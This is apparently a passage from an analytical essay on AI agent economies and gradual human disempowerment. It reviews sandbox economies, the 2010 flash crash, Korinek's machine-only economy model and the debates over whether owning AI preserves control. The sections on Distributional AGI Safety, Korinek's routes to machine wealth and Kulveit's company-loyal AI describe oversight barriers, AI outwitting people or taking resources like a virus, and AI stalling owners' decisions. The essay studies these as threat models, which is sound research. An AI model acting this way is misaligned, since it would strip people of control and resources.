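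Bias could also be deliberate. Shahidi and colleagues compare the agents a platform supplies to its customers with the shoes a bowling alley lends out. Such agents are convenient and work well on the platform, but they may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. People could bring their own agents instead, unless the platform blocked them. Even an unbiased agent may struggle when its user's wants are complicated. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things, some of them hard to put into words.

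Krier concedes that aligning an agent with its user, and showing that it is aligned, is the hardest part of his proposal. He relies on the law to set outer limits and mostly on competition within them, since he expects users to identify bad agents quickly and abandon them. Project Deal gives reason to doubt that they will. In two parallel runs of its market, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Users won't leave a bad agent if they can't tell it is bad. Reviews and independent tests could help, but people would have to trust those too.

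*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that everyone might have a loyal agent but argues that companies and governments would have agents too. Someone who sues a large company today faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal agent facing a corporate one with far more computing power would probably lose. A company's agents could also work together towards one goal, while its customers' agents would have a million different goals. Krier replies that agents would make it easy for people to organise. Ten thousand residents could form a bargaining group almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution, and governments could pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them. That might narrow the gap considerably where people want much the same thing, as a factory's neighbours usually do.

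Many deals would have no individual on either side. Shahidi and colleagues count firms as principals too, and in Critch's production web most trade is between companies. A purchasing agent could follow its company's instructions perfectly, but if an AI manager wrote them, they reflect a person's wishes only as far as the company's owners can direct that manager.

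## The view that the degree of separation is a design choice

In Alexander's story and McAllester's model, nobody decides how closely AI trade connects to the rest of the economy. In September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that people can decide this, at least in part, and should do so before agents' markets develop by accident. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The name comes from programming, where a sandbox is a closed space in which software can run without damaging anything outside.

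### Origins and boundaries

The framework classifies these economies by how they begin and how separate they are. An economy is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it results from many people adopting agents for their own reasons. Its boundary is permeable if events on either side affect the other side, and impermeable if they don't. Most real cases would fall in between.

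Research simulations are intentional and almost impermeable. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an artificial market for testing how well agents search and resist manipulation before they serve real customers. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows 100 agents for weeks in a closed economy that accounts for every unit of money, to see how prices, wages and wealth respond to shocks. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes a Harvard system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on problems in mathematics or hardware design. Their solutions could be used outside the simulation, although the money stays inside it.

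Anthropic's Project Deal was intentional, because the company set up the market, and permeable, because real snowboards changed hands. A spontaneous and permeable economy could arise if firms, one by one, adopted purchasing agents that paid ordinary suppliers in ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully permeable agent economy is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

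Examples of a spontaneous and impermeable economy are harder to find. They suggest that some separation could arise by itself if people and AIs found it hard to do business with each other. Critch and Russell's production web separates itself in roughly this way, but it would be only partly impermeable, as people would certainly notice it using up their farmland and water. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) tests whether loans, promises and trades of votes for access to work arise among agents whose world enforces accounts and voting but not promises. Any such exchange would be spontaneous, though researchers designed its separation from human markets.

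### Why no one controls the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, spontaneous and highly permeable agent economy unless something changes. They also think a fully sealed agent economy "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses outside it. If they are right, agents would begin inside the human economy, as Alexander's battery company does, and any separation would have to develop later.

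They describe permeability as a collective property, citing the economist Thomas Schelling. It results from people's choices, but no single person, company or government sets it. Suppose ten banks can each gain 3 by connecting their trading agents directly to ordinary markets, and each connection adds 0.5 to every bank's expected losses from crashes. Whatever the others do, a bank that connects gains 3 and adds only 0.5 to its own expected losses. But if all ten connect, each gains 3 and has expected losses of 5.

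In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find a similar gap in a model of cyberattacks. In their model, firms acting separately spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further trouble at one firm can spread. The degree of separation is therefore a design choice mainly for regulators, or for companies that can make a binding agreement. A bank that disconnected by itself would give up its gain of 3 and still suffer from the other nine connections.

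### The flash crash

Tomašev and colleagues take the flash crash of May 6, 2010 as a warning of what could pass through a permeable boundary. US share prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), the main indices fell more than 5% within five minutes from about 2:40 p.m., then recovered by more than 5% within ten minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average reached its low of 9,872.57 between 2:45 and 2:47 and closed at 10,520.32, down 3.2% on the day.

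A large sale in one market came first. According to the regulators' account, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund group began at 2:32 to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands, it would try to sell 1,800, or 3,600 if the volume doubled, even if much of the extra trading was other programs reselling contracts they had just bought from it.

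Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so the fall spread to the stock market. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the futures had almost fully recovered by 3:08.

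Tomašev and colleagues oversimplify a little when they blame automated trading algorithms for triggering the crash. Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Testing each program separately might have revealed nothing wrong, because the trouble came from how the programs behaved together when there were too few buyers.

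Cutting the link between futures and shares would have kept the fall from spreading to the stock market. It would also have defeated the purpose of the sale, since the futures could protect the fund only if their price moved with that of its shares. A barrier around one market can also shift problems to another. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that afternoon. The CFTC and SEC staff reported that some observers thought the delay had calmed prices, while others thought it had sent orders to exchanges that were still trading at full speed, where there were fewer buyers.

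### Currencies, gates and partitions

A separate currency for agents would put a layer between their rapid trading and everyone else's money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that different communities or purposes could have their own currencies, so that one could fail without bringing down the rest. Each user might start with the same amount, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Agents would then bid for shared computing power or data on their users' behalf. At the end of the auction, no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. This would partly answer McAllester's complaint that rich people get more votes in a market, but it would cover only the resources being auctioned, and more capable agents might still bid better.

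*ClawCoin* (2026) proposes an agent currency tied to the cost of the computing that agents must keep buying to operate. An agent with $100 can buy 100 units of computing at $1 each, but only 50 if the price rises to $2. A coin that always bought the same amount of computing would let agents plan ahead, but it wouldn't protect their owners from the price rise. Anyone funding an agent from a dollar salary would have to pay twice as much for each coin.

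Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that people might supervise the exchange of agents' currency for ordinary money. Suppose a regulator lets people and agents convert no more than $1 million a day in total, and the agents' currency then loses half its value in an hour. The cap would stop a rush into dollars from disrupting other markets. But if people held $50 million of the currency, most of them couldn't convert it before it lost value, so the cap would protect bystanders much better than people holding the currency.

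Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose stronger barriers in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper with several of the same authors. They worry that a network of agents could together become as capable as a general-purpose AI, even if no single agent was one. They want the agents' market kept apart from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, with people checking code, payments and messages before these take effect outside. They admit that the volume could make such checks impractical. If agents made 100,000 requests a day and each took two minutes to review, the reviews would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. The earlier paper proposes that automated overseers handle routine cases and pass only the hardest to people, which would leave AI running most of the barrier.

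*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes partitions within the agents' market itself. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach one that retrieves data. If trading became dangerously fast in one sub-market, automatic controls could raise its transaction costs or limit its requests, and halt everything only as a last resort. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would instead separate the human economy from the agents' by reserving some services for humans and taxing the surplus that agents generate.

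These walls do little against a fault that the markets on both sides share. Suppose ten separate markets each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is negligible. If every market's agents use the same AI model and the 2% is the chance of a serious flaw in that model, the chance that all ten fail together is also 2%. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this, in which adding more agents never removes the risk from a model they share. Separating the agents' technical connections may not stop trouble from spreading between them either, because a compromised agent can also persuade others to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee's model uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show how large the danger is.

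*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that agents with similar models and training data could adopt the same strategy without agreeing to. The paper overstates the contrast with people when it says their correlated behavior is always intentional, because depositors can cause a bank run without planning it together.

If AI traders behaved better, their markets might need less separation from human markets. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates markets in which AI firms undercut one another in a destructive price spiral, and finds that "stabilizing" firms can hold prices above the cost of production. In a real market, someone would have to supply these firms, and a price floor that saves sellers from ruin could also make customers overpay.

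### Protection in one direction, influence in the other

A barrier that protects people from agents may also stop agents from responding to people. Suppose the rules let only a fifth of any change cross the boundary in either direction. If prices among the agents fall by half, prices outside fall by only a tenth. But if people halve their spending on a product, the agents see orders fall by only a tenth and keep making most of what people no longer want. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related "leakage problem", in which every channel that makes the agents useful could also let out dangerous capabilities or cascading failures. But those channels also carry the purchases that McAllester relies on to give production its purpose.

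People could steer a well-insulated economy without buying anything from it. In the "mission economies" that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents would earn their currency by contributing to a public goal, such as addressing climate change. This would give the agents a human purpose, but the people who set the goal and write the payment rules, rather than shoppers, would choose that purpose. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the usual objections to such programs, including that governments may pick favored companies or harm one goal while pursuing another.

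Their definition of permeability covers influence in both directions, but using one word for both hides an important difference between them. Each percentage in the table is the share of a change on one side that reaches the other.

| Economy | Agents' effect on people | People's effect on agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agents with small prepaid budgets | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Agents trading freely in ordinary markets | 50% | 50% | 50% |
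| AI firms that outbid households for energy and ignore what they buy | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A single scale would give all three economies the same score, even though the first serves people and can barely hurt them, while the third can hurt them badly and hardly responds to them. The third resembles what *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls a "Hollow Economy", which has a lot of measured activity and little human control. Telling the three apart would require measuring people's influence on each economy separately from its influence on them.

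The first arrangement is easy to build on a small scale. An agent with a prepaid $200 and no power to borrow can't lose more than that, and its owner can change its instructions or take back what remains. Building it for a whole economy would be much harder, because agents also compete with people for physical resources. If AI firms and households use the same power grid, a surge in the firms' demand can raise household bills no matter which currency the firms use among themselves. Limiting the firms' electricity use would protect households more directly.

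Insulation also affects how much leverage people have over AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces that leverage to what AI needs from people and the harm people can do if bargaining fails. A government that controls the boundary has both kinds of leverage as long as the agents' power stations and chip factories are on the human side, because it can cut off supplies. If the agents' own firms run those facilities inside the boundary, closing it may do them very little harm, while people lose whatever the agents had been selling them. Designers of the boundary would therefore have to decide which supplies to keep outside, as well as how money and messages should cross it.

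## Whether an economy needs human buyers

An obvious objection to Alexander's battery company example is that the company would run out of customers. Machines don't buy groceries or holidays. If companies stopped paying people, few people could afford their products, and production would have to fall. On this view, an economy can't leave people behind as it grows, because it needs them as buyers.

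### Ghost GDP

The investment research firm Citrini (2026) built a widely read story on this idea, written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic crisis. The preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the story a scenario and not a prediction. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

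In the memo, companies begin replacing office workers with AI in early 2026. Profits rise, companies spend them on more computing power, and output grows quickly. But the displaced workers take worse-paid jobs and spend less. Companies that sell to them come under pressure and cut costs by replacing more of their own workers with AI. One of Citrini's examples is the software company ServiceNow, which charges for each employee who uses its product. When its customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licenses, and ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and buying more AI.

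The damage then spreads to lenders. American mortgages total about $13 trillion, and banks made those loans assuming borrowers would keep earning roughly what they earned when they borrowed. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%.

Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. It imagines a cluster of chips in North Dakota producing what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to produce. Unlike the workers, who would have spent their wages in shops and restaurants, the machines buy no discretionary goods.

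The cluster buys no discretionary goods, but it still needs electricity, repairs and new chips, and its owners receive the profits. In the memo itself, companies put record profits back into computing power. So some of the money that used to go to restaurants goes to chipmakers and builders instead, and circulates there.

### What the accounts can settle

*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, relies on the fact that GDP equals final demand, so if output rises, spending must have risen too.

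Suppose GDP is 100, with 70 of consumption and 30 of investment, and automation then cuts consumption to 50. If investment doubles to 60, GDP rises to 110. If investment rises only to 40, GDP falls to 90. Total spending equals output in both cases.

This objection works well against the phrase "Ghost GDP", but less well against the rest of the story. The two sides of the accounts also match in a depression. If a carmaker can't sell a car, statisticians count it as inventory investment, and the carmaker soon makes fewer cars. So measured output can't keep rising while total spending collapses, but both can boom and then crash, which is roughly the order of events in the memo.

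Citadel Securities argues more convincingly that owners still spend some of their income, though a smaller share than workers do, and can reinvest the rest or lose part of it in tax. A lasting collapse in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, the replacement of nearly all workers, almost no new investment, no government response and no limit on computing power. The absence of a limit is doubtful because automation makes computing power scarcer. If AI comes to cost more than a person for some task, companies will keep the person. There will be fewer such tasks as chips get cheaper, and the people who do them may not be paid well.

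The firm also points out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. These figures suggest that the spiral hadn't begun by February 2026, but they are very little help in predicting 2028.

History partly supports Citrini. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s. If he is right, workers can miss out on growth for decades. But growth continued during both periods, so somebody was buying the extra output. The pause is therefore better evidence that workers can fall behind than that demand will collapse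 when they do.

Investment already makes up for some weakness elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that the boom in AI-related capital spending has given exceptional support to aggregate demand, and Citadel Securities puts that spending at about $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. But companies that build data centers mostly expect paying customers. If people were going to keep buying less, high investment would depend on someone wanting more machines for a reason other than selling things to people.

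### Layoffs and lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies that do depend on human customers might not stop even if they see the danger.

Suppose ten firms sell in the same market and pay each worker 10. AI can do a worker's job for 6, so a firm saves 4 by replacing one. The worker used to spend 6 in this market but now spends nothing there, and the ten firms share the lost sales equally. The firm that replaced the worker loses 0.6 in sales, so it gains 3.4 overall. The other nine lose 5.4 between them. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves 4 and loses 6, so each ends up 2 worse off. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine replaced theirs would do even worse, losing 5.4 and saving nothing.

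In the full model, each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate, and each further job is harder to automate than the last. Let w be the wage, c the cost of having AI do the job, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. The sales that the market loses when one job goes are

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here η is the share of the lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the share of their income that workers spend in this market. As long as the results lie between 0 and 1, the share of jobs each firm automates and the share that would maximize the firms' combined profit are

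Each firm's choice: (w − c − ℓ/N) / k

Best for all firms together: (w − c − ℓ) / k

The only difference is that each firm counts its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N, instead of all of them. One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms, with c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, so ℓ is 0.35 if the wage is 1. The firms automate 65% of jobs, although 35% would be best for them. At 65%, automation adds only about a quarter as much to their profits as it would at 35%, and workers' income falls to 55% of its original level instead of 76%.

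More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller fraction of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and stop at 35%. A universal basic income would support sales but wouldn't change the firms' choice, because they would receive the same extra sales however many people they laid off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be 5.4, which would turn a firm's gain of 3.4 into a loss of 2.

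In the main version of the model, owners spend none of their profits in the market. In an extension, they spend some, which offsets part of the lost sales but may not offset all of them. In the ten-firm example, each firm would still lose 2 in sales per job even if owners spent all 4 they had saved.

The other 6 now goes to the AI supplier, which will presumably spend much of it on chips, electricity and buildings. The model leaves out these purchases because it covers only one market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one market understates the danger, since people who lose their jobs cut their spending everywhere. But a model of the whole economy would also have to include what AI suppliers buy, which could make the total loss of demand much smaller. So the paper convincingly explains how firms that sell to people could damage their own market, but it doesn't show that an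 economy would run out of buyers.

Automation could disappoint for reasons other than lost demand. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is both the only seller and the only employer. When the firm's capital becomes able to work without labor, the rise in productivity doesn't necessarily lead to growth.

### Counting machines as buyers

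*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops the assumption that production must end with a human purchase. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats both as suppliers of labor that use resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. He calls this use of resources absorption, and it includes a family's food and schooling as well as a server's electricity, repairs and eventual replacement.

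All output goes to one or the other:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y

Y is total output, Xₕ is what people absorb and Xₘ is what machines absorb. Machines don't have to want anything to absorb output. Korinek (2018) points out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness. A power company can sell electricity to a data center without knowing whether any machine there is conscious.

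In the simplest version of the model, people and machines can do the same work, and output is

Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

- T is the amount of a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land.
- Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines.
- Aₕ and Aₘ are the productivity of one person and one machine.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the scarce resource matters. In a competitive market, its owners receive a share α of output as rent, and people and machines earn the rest by working.

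Because T is fixed, doubling the number of people and machines less than doubles output. Each type also has a subsistence need, sₕ or sₘ, which is the amount that keeps its numbers constant. If people absorb more than sₕ each, their numbers grow, and if they absorb less, their numbers shrink. The same is true of machines and sₘ. In a steady state neither number changes, so every person and machine absorbs exactly its subsistence need:

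sₕLₕ + sₘLₘ = Y

### The economy with the highest GDP

Let T = 1, α = 0.5, Aₕ = 1 and Aₘ = 4, with subsistence needs of 1 each. A machine then does four times as much work as a person and costs the same to keep. The steady-state condition becomes

Lₕ + Lₘ = √(Lₕ + 4Lₘ)

With no machines, Lₕ must equal its own square root, so there is 1 person (the unit could be a billion people) and output is 1. With no people, Lₘ must equal √(4Lₘ), so there are 4 machines and output is 4.

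The best steady state for people lies between these. People gain from adding machines until one more machine produces only the 1 unit it absorbs. An extra machine adds (1 − α)AₘY/(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ) to output. In this example AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ equals Y², so the extra output is 2/Y, which falls to 1 when output reaches 2. An output of 2 requires Lₕ + Lₘ = 2 and Lₕ + 4Lₘ = 4, so there are 4/3 people and 2/3 of a machine. The table also includes one of the many steady states between this one and the economy without people.

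| Steady state | People | Machines | Output | Share of the rent that people receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Best for people | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 100% |
| Shared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 56% |
| Machines alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

GDP is highest in the economy without people. It is also higher in the shared economy than in the one that is best for people, although the shared economy has a quarter fewer people. GDP per person would be an even worse guide, because it would be highest just before the last people disappeared.

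Machines can be very good for people if they are productive enough. With output at 2, the economy supports a third more people than people could support on their own. If Aₘ were 1.5 instead of 4, the first machine would add only 0.75 to output while using up 1, and people would do better without it.

But people benefit from the machines because they own land. At an output of 2, a person earns only 0.25 by working, a quarter of what they need to survive, and gets the other 0.75 from rent. Owning the machines brings in nothing, because each machine uses up everything it earns. Korinek therefore notes that this steady state could describe an economy where people own everything, including the machines, or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke".

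The assumption that the population grows until everyone lives at subsistence is hard to accept for rich countries. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, presents it as one version among several, relevant mainly to poorer countries. If the population stayed at 1 and people owned all the land, 0.75 machines would give the same output of 2, and each person could absorb 1.25. People would benefit through a higher standard of living instead of a larger population.

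### Why Korinek calls the need for human demand a fallacy

In the economy with only machines, 4 machines make 4 units of output and absorb all 4, so nothing is left unsold even though no person buys anything. Korinek therefore writes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible" and rejects as a "fallacy" the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand.

Such an economy could also grow. Suppose the number of machines changes in proportion to what each one absorbs, so it doubles when each absorbs twice its subsistence need. One machine alone makes 2 units of output, which support 2 machines in the next period. The number of machines then rises to 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approaches 4. Growth stops because land runs out, not because there are too few customers. This resembles Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, but with a limit on its expansion.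 It also fits Kantorovich's theorem, which works for any objective, not only human purchases.

Korinek uses horses to illustrate how two species can depend on each other until one stops being useful. Farmers once used a lot of land to feed horses. Tractors ended most of that demand, and farmers put the land to other uses. The number of horses fell sharply, but farming didn't collapse when it lost this large group of consumers.

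Still, Korinek's argument establishes less than the word "fallacy" suggests. His equation Xₕ + Xₘ = Y assumes that somebody absorbs whatever the economy produces. The model has no money, debts or unsold goods, so it can't produce the kind of slump Citrini describes. It does show that machines could make enough to keep themselves going, and that a market could balance with machines as the only buyers. An economy might still go through years of unemployment and bankruptcies before reaching that point, so Citrini could be right about the next few years even if Korinek is right about what is possible in the end.

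### What would keep people from disappearing

Korinek then considers what happens if machines keep getting more productive. In the long run, the number of people and the value of their work both fall towards zero, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The economy stays at the steady state that is best for people, because machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
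3. Human labor is essential for making something that machines can't do without.

The condition about resources might hold if people lived off farmland while machines ran in orbit on sunlight, but it would fail if both needed the same land or energy. The condition about labor might hold if chip factories always needed some task that only people could do, but that becomes harder to believe as AI improves. Neither condition can hold in the worked example, where there is one scarce resource that everyone needs and machines can do all the work.

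The remaining source of income is property. If Aₘ rises from 4 to 100, the best steady state for people has about 25 people, 25 machines and output of 50. Each person earns only 0.01 by working and gets the other 0.99 from rent, so the condition protects human labor only in the sense that there are still people who could work.

Korinek's condition about property is stricter than this example requires. Suppose people permanently owned a quarter of the land and machines owned the rest. With Aₘ at 100, there would be about 11 people, far more than the 4/3 people in the original example. So machines can own most of the land without driving people out, as long as they can't keep acquiring more. Korinek suggests they might keep acquiring more if they were more productive or more patient than people.

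One of his policy proposals would deal with this directly by reserving some property for people and restricting the rights to it, perhaps by making land impossible to sell. He also suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income and steering the development of technology. A guaranteed income needs a source of tax revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that taxes on human consumption may raise too little once AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. They would tax the AI systems themselves and treat the tax as a harvest. Taking more now leaves the systems with less to grow on and less to tax later, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

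### Where machines would get the money

Korinek's model compares different divisions of output between people and machines, but it doesn't explain how an economy would move from one to another. Under the division that is best for people, machines receive only their upkeep. To receive more, they need a claim on the rent, which someone has to either give them or lose to them.

He lists several ways this could happen. People might give AI systems some initial property, and the systems might then accumulate more. Very intelligent systems might outwit people and gain at their expense. They might also take resources without paying, as a computer virus does when it uses someone else's machine. The model provides no evidence about how likely any of these is.

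Current law makes the most direct route difficult, because AI agents can't own property. But Korinek also suggests that large technology companies could be early examples of what he has in mind. They use a lot of resources to maintain and improve themselves, and they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have limited control. A company like this can buy machines with its profits year after year without any machine owning property.

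So an economy in which machines produce for machines is coherent in theory, if the machines can do all the work of sustaining themselves and control enough land, energy and other resources to do so. That doesn't make it likely. Better technology might supply the machines, but as long as people own the resources, they could refuse to hand them over. A company that reinvests everything could carry on without human customers, so a great deal depends on whether its shareholders could make it pay out its profits instead.

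## Whether owning the machines means directing them

Owning something usually means having legal title to it, a right to its income and control over what happens to it, but a person can have one of these without the others. Shareholders who want a company to pay out its profits, for example, have to get its managers to do it. A founder who sells most of a company's shares may keep shares that carry ten votes each. The investors then hold most of the title and receive most of the profits, while the founder still decides what the company does. Pension savers usually have even less control, because the pension fund casts the votes.

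In the long run, though, owners' income depends on control. Shareholders in a company that hasn't paid a dividend for years can still make money by selling their shares, but only because buyers expect the company to pay its shareholders eventually. If everyone knew that AI managers would reinvest every dollar forever and that no vote could stop them, the shares would be worth very little, however many factories the company owned.

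### The case that ownership is enough

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted on LessWrong in 2025, that people could lose all their wages and still keep their economic power. The machines' earnings would go to their human owners, who wouldn't need to understand the new economy because very capable AI could invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for clients today.

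Davidson also considers what would happen if AI systems earned wages of their own. Companies can make more computing hardware fairly quickly, so competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If an AI worker earned $1 an hour and cost 40 cents to run, more copies would enter the market until the wage was close to 40 cents and each AI had almost nothing left to save. If AI systems somehow kept earning more than they cost to run, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

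He doesn't think the pressure to automate changes this. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI make decisions quickly and without supervision, but no reason to let it keep the proceeds. People might gain control by delegating, since an AI with the same goals would often make better decisions than they would. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, also sees benefits in handing over decisions, citing research since 1954 in which statistical prediction beats human judgment in some fields. But he worries that competition could eventually leave people out altogether.

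Davidson does expect a small number of people to own most of the wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public stock in the United States is above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means equal holdings and 1 means that one person owns everything. So even if people own the machines, most people would own little or no share of them.

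Growiec and his co-authors favor universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the income from capital that they couldn't sell or add to. Davidson suggests a similar scheme in which the state would tax AI, give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns. Either scheme would spread income widely, but control is harder to spread, because someone with one of a hundred million equal stakes has almost no influence over a company, and someone who can't sell their stake can't threaten to leave.

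### Whom a company's AI would serve

Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that people could lose control even if AI did what its developers wanted, because a company's AI would serve the company and not the people who nominally run or own it. An AI loyal to a mining company and one loyal to its shareholders would behave identically while the shareholders wanted growth. If the shareholders voted to close the company and share out the cash, the AI loyal to them would sell the mines, but the AI loyal to the company might look for every lawful reason to delay.

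Davidson asks why the people in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's answer is strongest for governments. An AI loyal to a president personally, instead of to the state, would make the president something like a dictator, and citizens would have good reason to resist it. Few people would object to a company's AI obeying its shareholders. But in a company with a million small shareholders, only the board can write that instruction, and it may prefer an AI that protects the company.

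Income can also stay in someone's name after they have lost any say over it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the money, but today the king has practically no influence over them.

Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through force and the fear of it, not through a slow process that nobody noticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, having seen what happened to kings who refused. If AI followed that pattern, some owners would lose control by force before others surrendered it, which is closer to the usual idea of an AI takeover than to gradual drift.

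Kulveit also expects owners to depend on the state more than they do now, but Davidson answers that property already depends entirely on state enforcement. According to a further reply in the discussion, workers who lose their savings when that protection fails can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on their investments may have nothing to fall back on.

Duvenaud compares people in this position to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them, and some have index funds. But the government and private companies keep taxing or bidding for forest land, and eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, then go broke paying rent. He admits that the analogy is complicated.

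Taxes put more pressure on owners to sell than high bids do, because an owner can refuse an offer for land but not a tax based on its market value. If a forest earns 5 a year and the tax is 1% of its value, the owner can pay while the forest is worth 300. Once the city's growth raises its value to 10,000, the tax is 100 and the owner has to sell. The sale would make the owner rich, at least for a while. The monkeys would end up broke only if rents rose faster than their investments and the government didn't care enough to exempt them.

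### The example of the landed aristocracy

In the 2025 essay "Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment", Beren Millidge asks why landowners lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution. They began with most of the capital and great political power, and industry needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries they had become fairly minor players, in many countries without a revolution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the essay in support of its argument.

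Millidge's explanation is partly that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned higher returns than farmland and could expand much faster. Landowners could have protected themselves by investing in everything, but most of the growth came from new companies that were hard to identify or buy into early. Index funds have the same weakness today, because they mainly track companies that are already large.

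Landowners also couldn't tell how much their land was worth to industry. A site might be worth 10 a year to a farmer and 100 to a manufacturer. If the landowner knew only farming and asked for 15, the manufacturer kept the other 85. Millidge thinks AI agents could build up capital in the same way, by understanding a project much better than the people who finance it.

Even small losses would add up. If people lost 1% of their share to AI in each round of growth, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. At 10% a round, they would have less than half after seven. Millidge also argues that investors have little control over companies even while they own them. A manager knows and cares more about the company than an investor with stakes in hundreds does, so investors can usually do little beyond preventing the worst abuses. With AI managers, people might lose practical control long before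 they lost most of the capital.

This last argument is better than the historical one, because the manufacturers who overtook the landowners were also people, so the Industrial Revolution moved wealth from some people to others. When an investor misses a promising company, the gains usually go to other people too. A participant in the debate over Davidson's notes pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That restriction benefited the people who could invest, not AI systems.

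AI could take the manufacturers' place only if it worked for itself. A commenter on Millidge's essay made this point by imagining that aristocrats with half the capital also had half of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would presumably have kept their half of the capital. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build AI agents that act independently of people's wishes, and expects such agents to come from mistakes, malicious developers or a slow increase in autonomy. He also thinks most people could live far better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrank.

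### A human economy and an AI economy side by side

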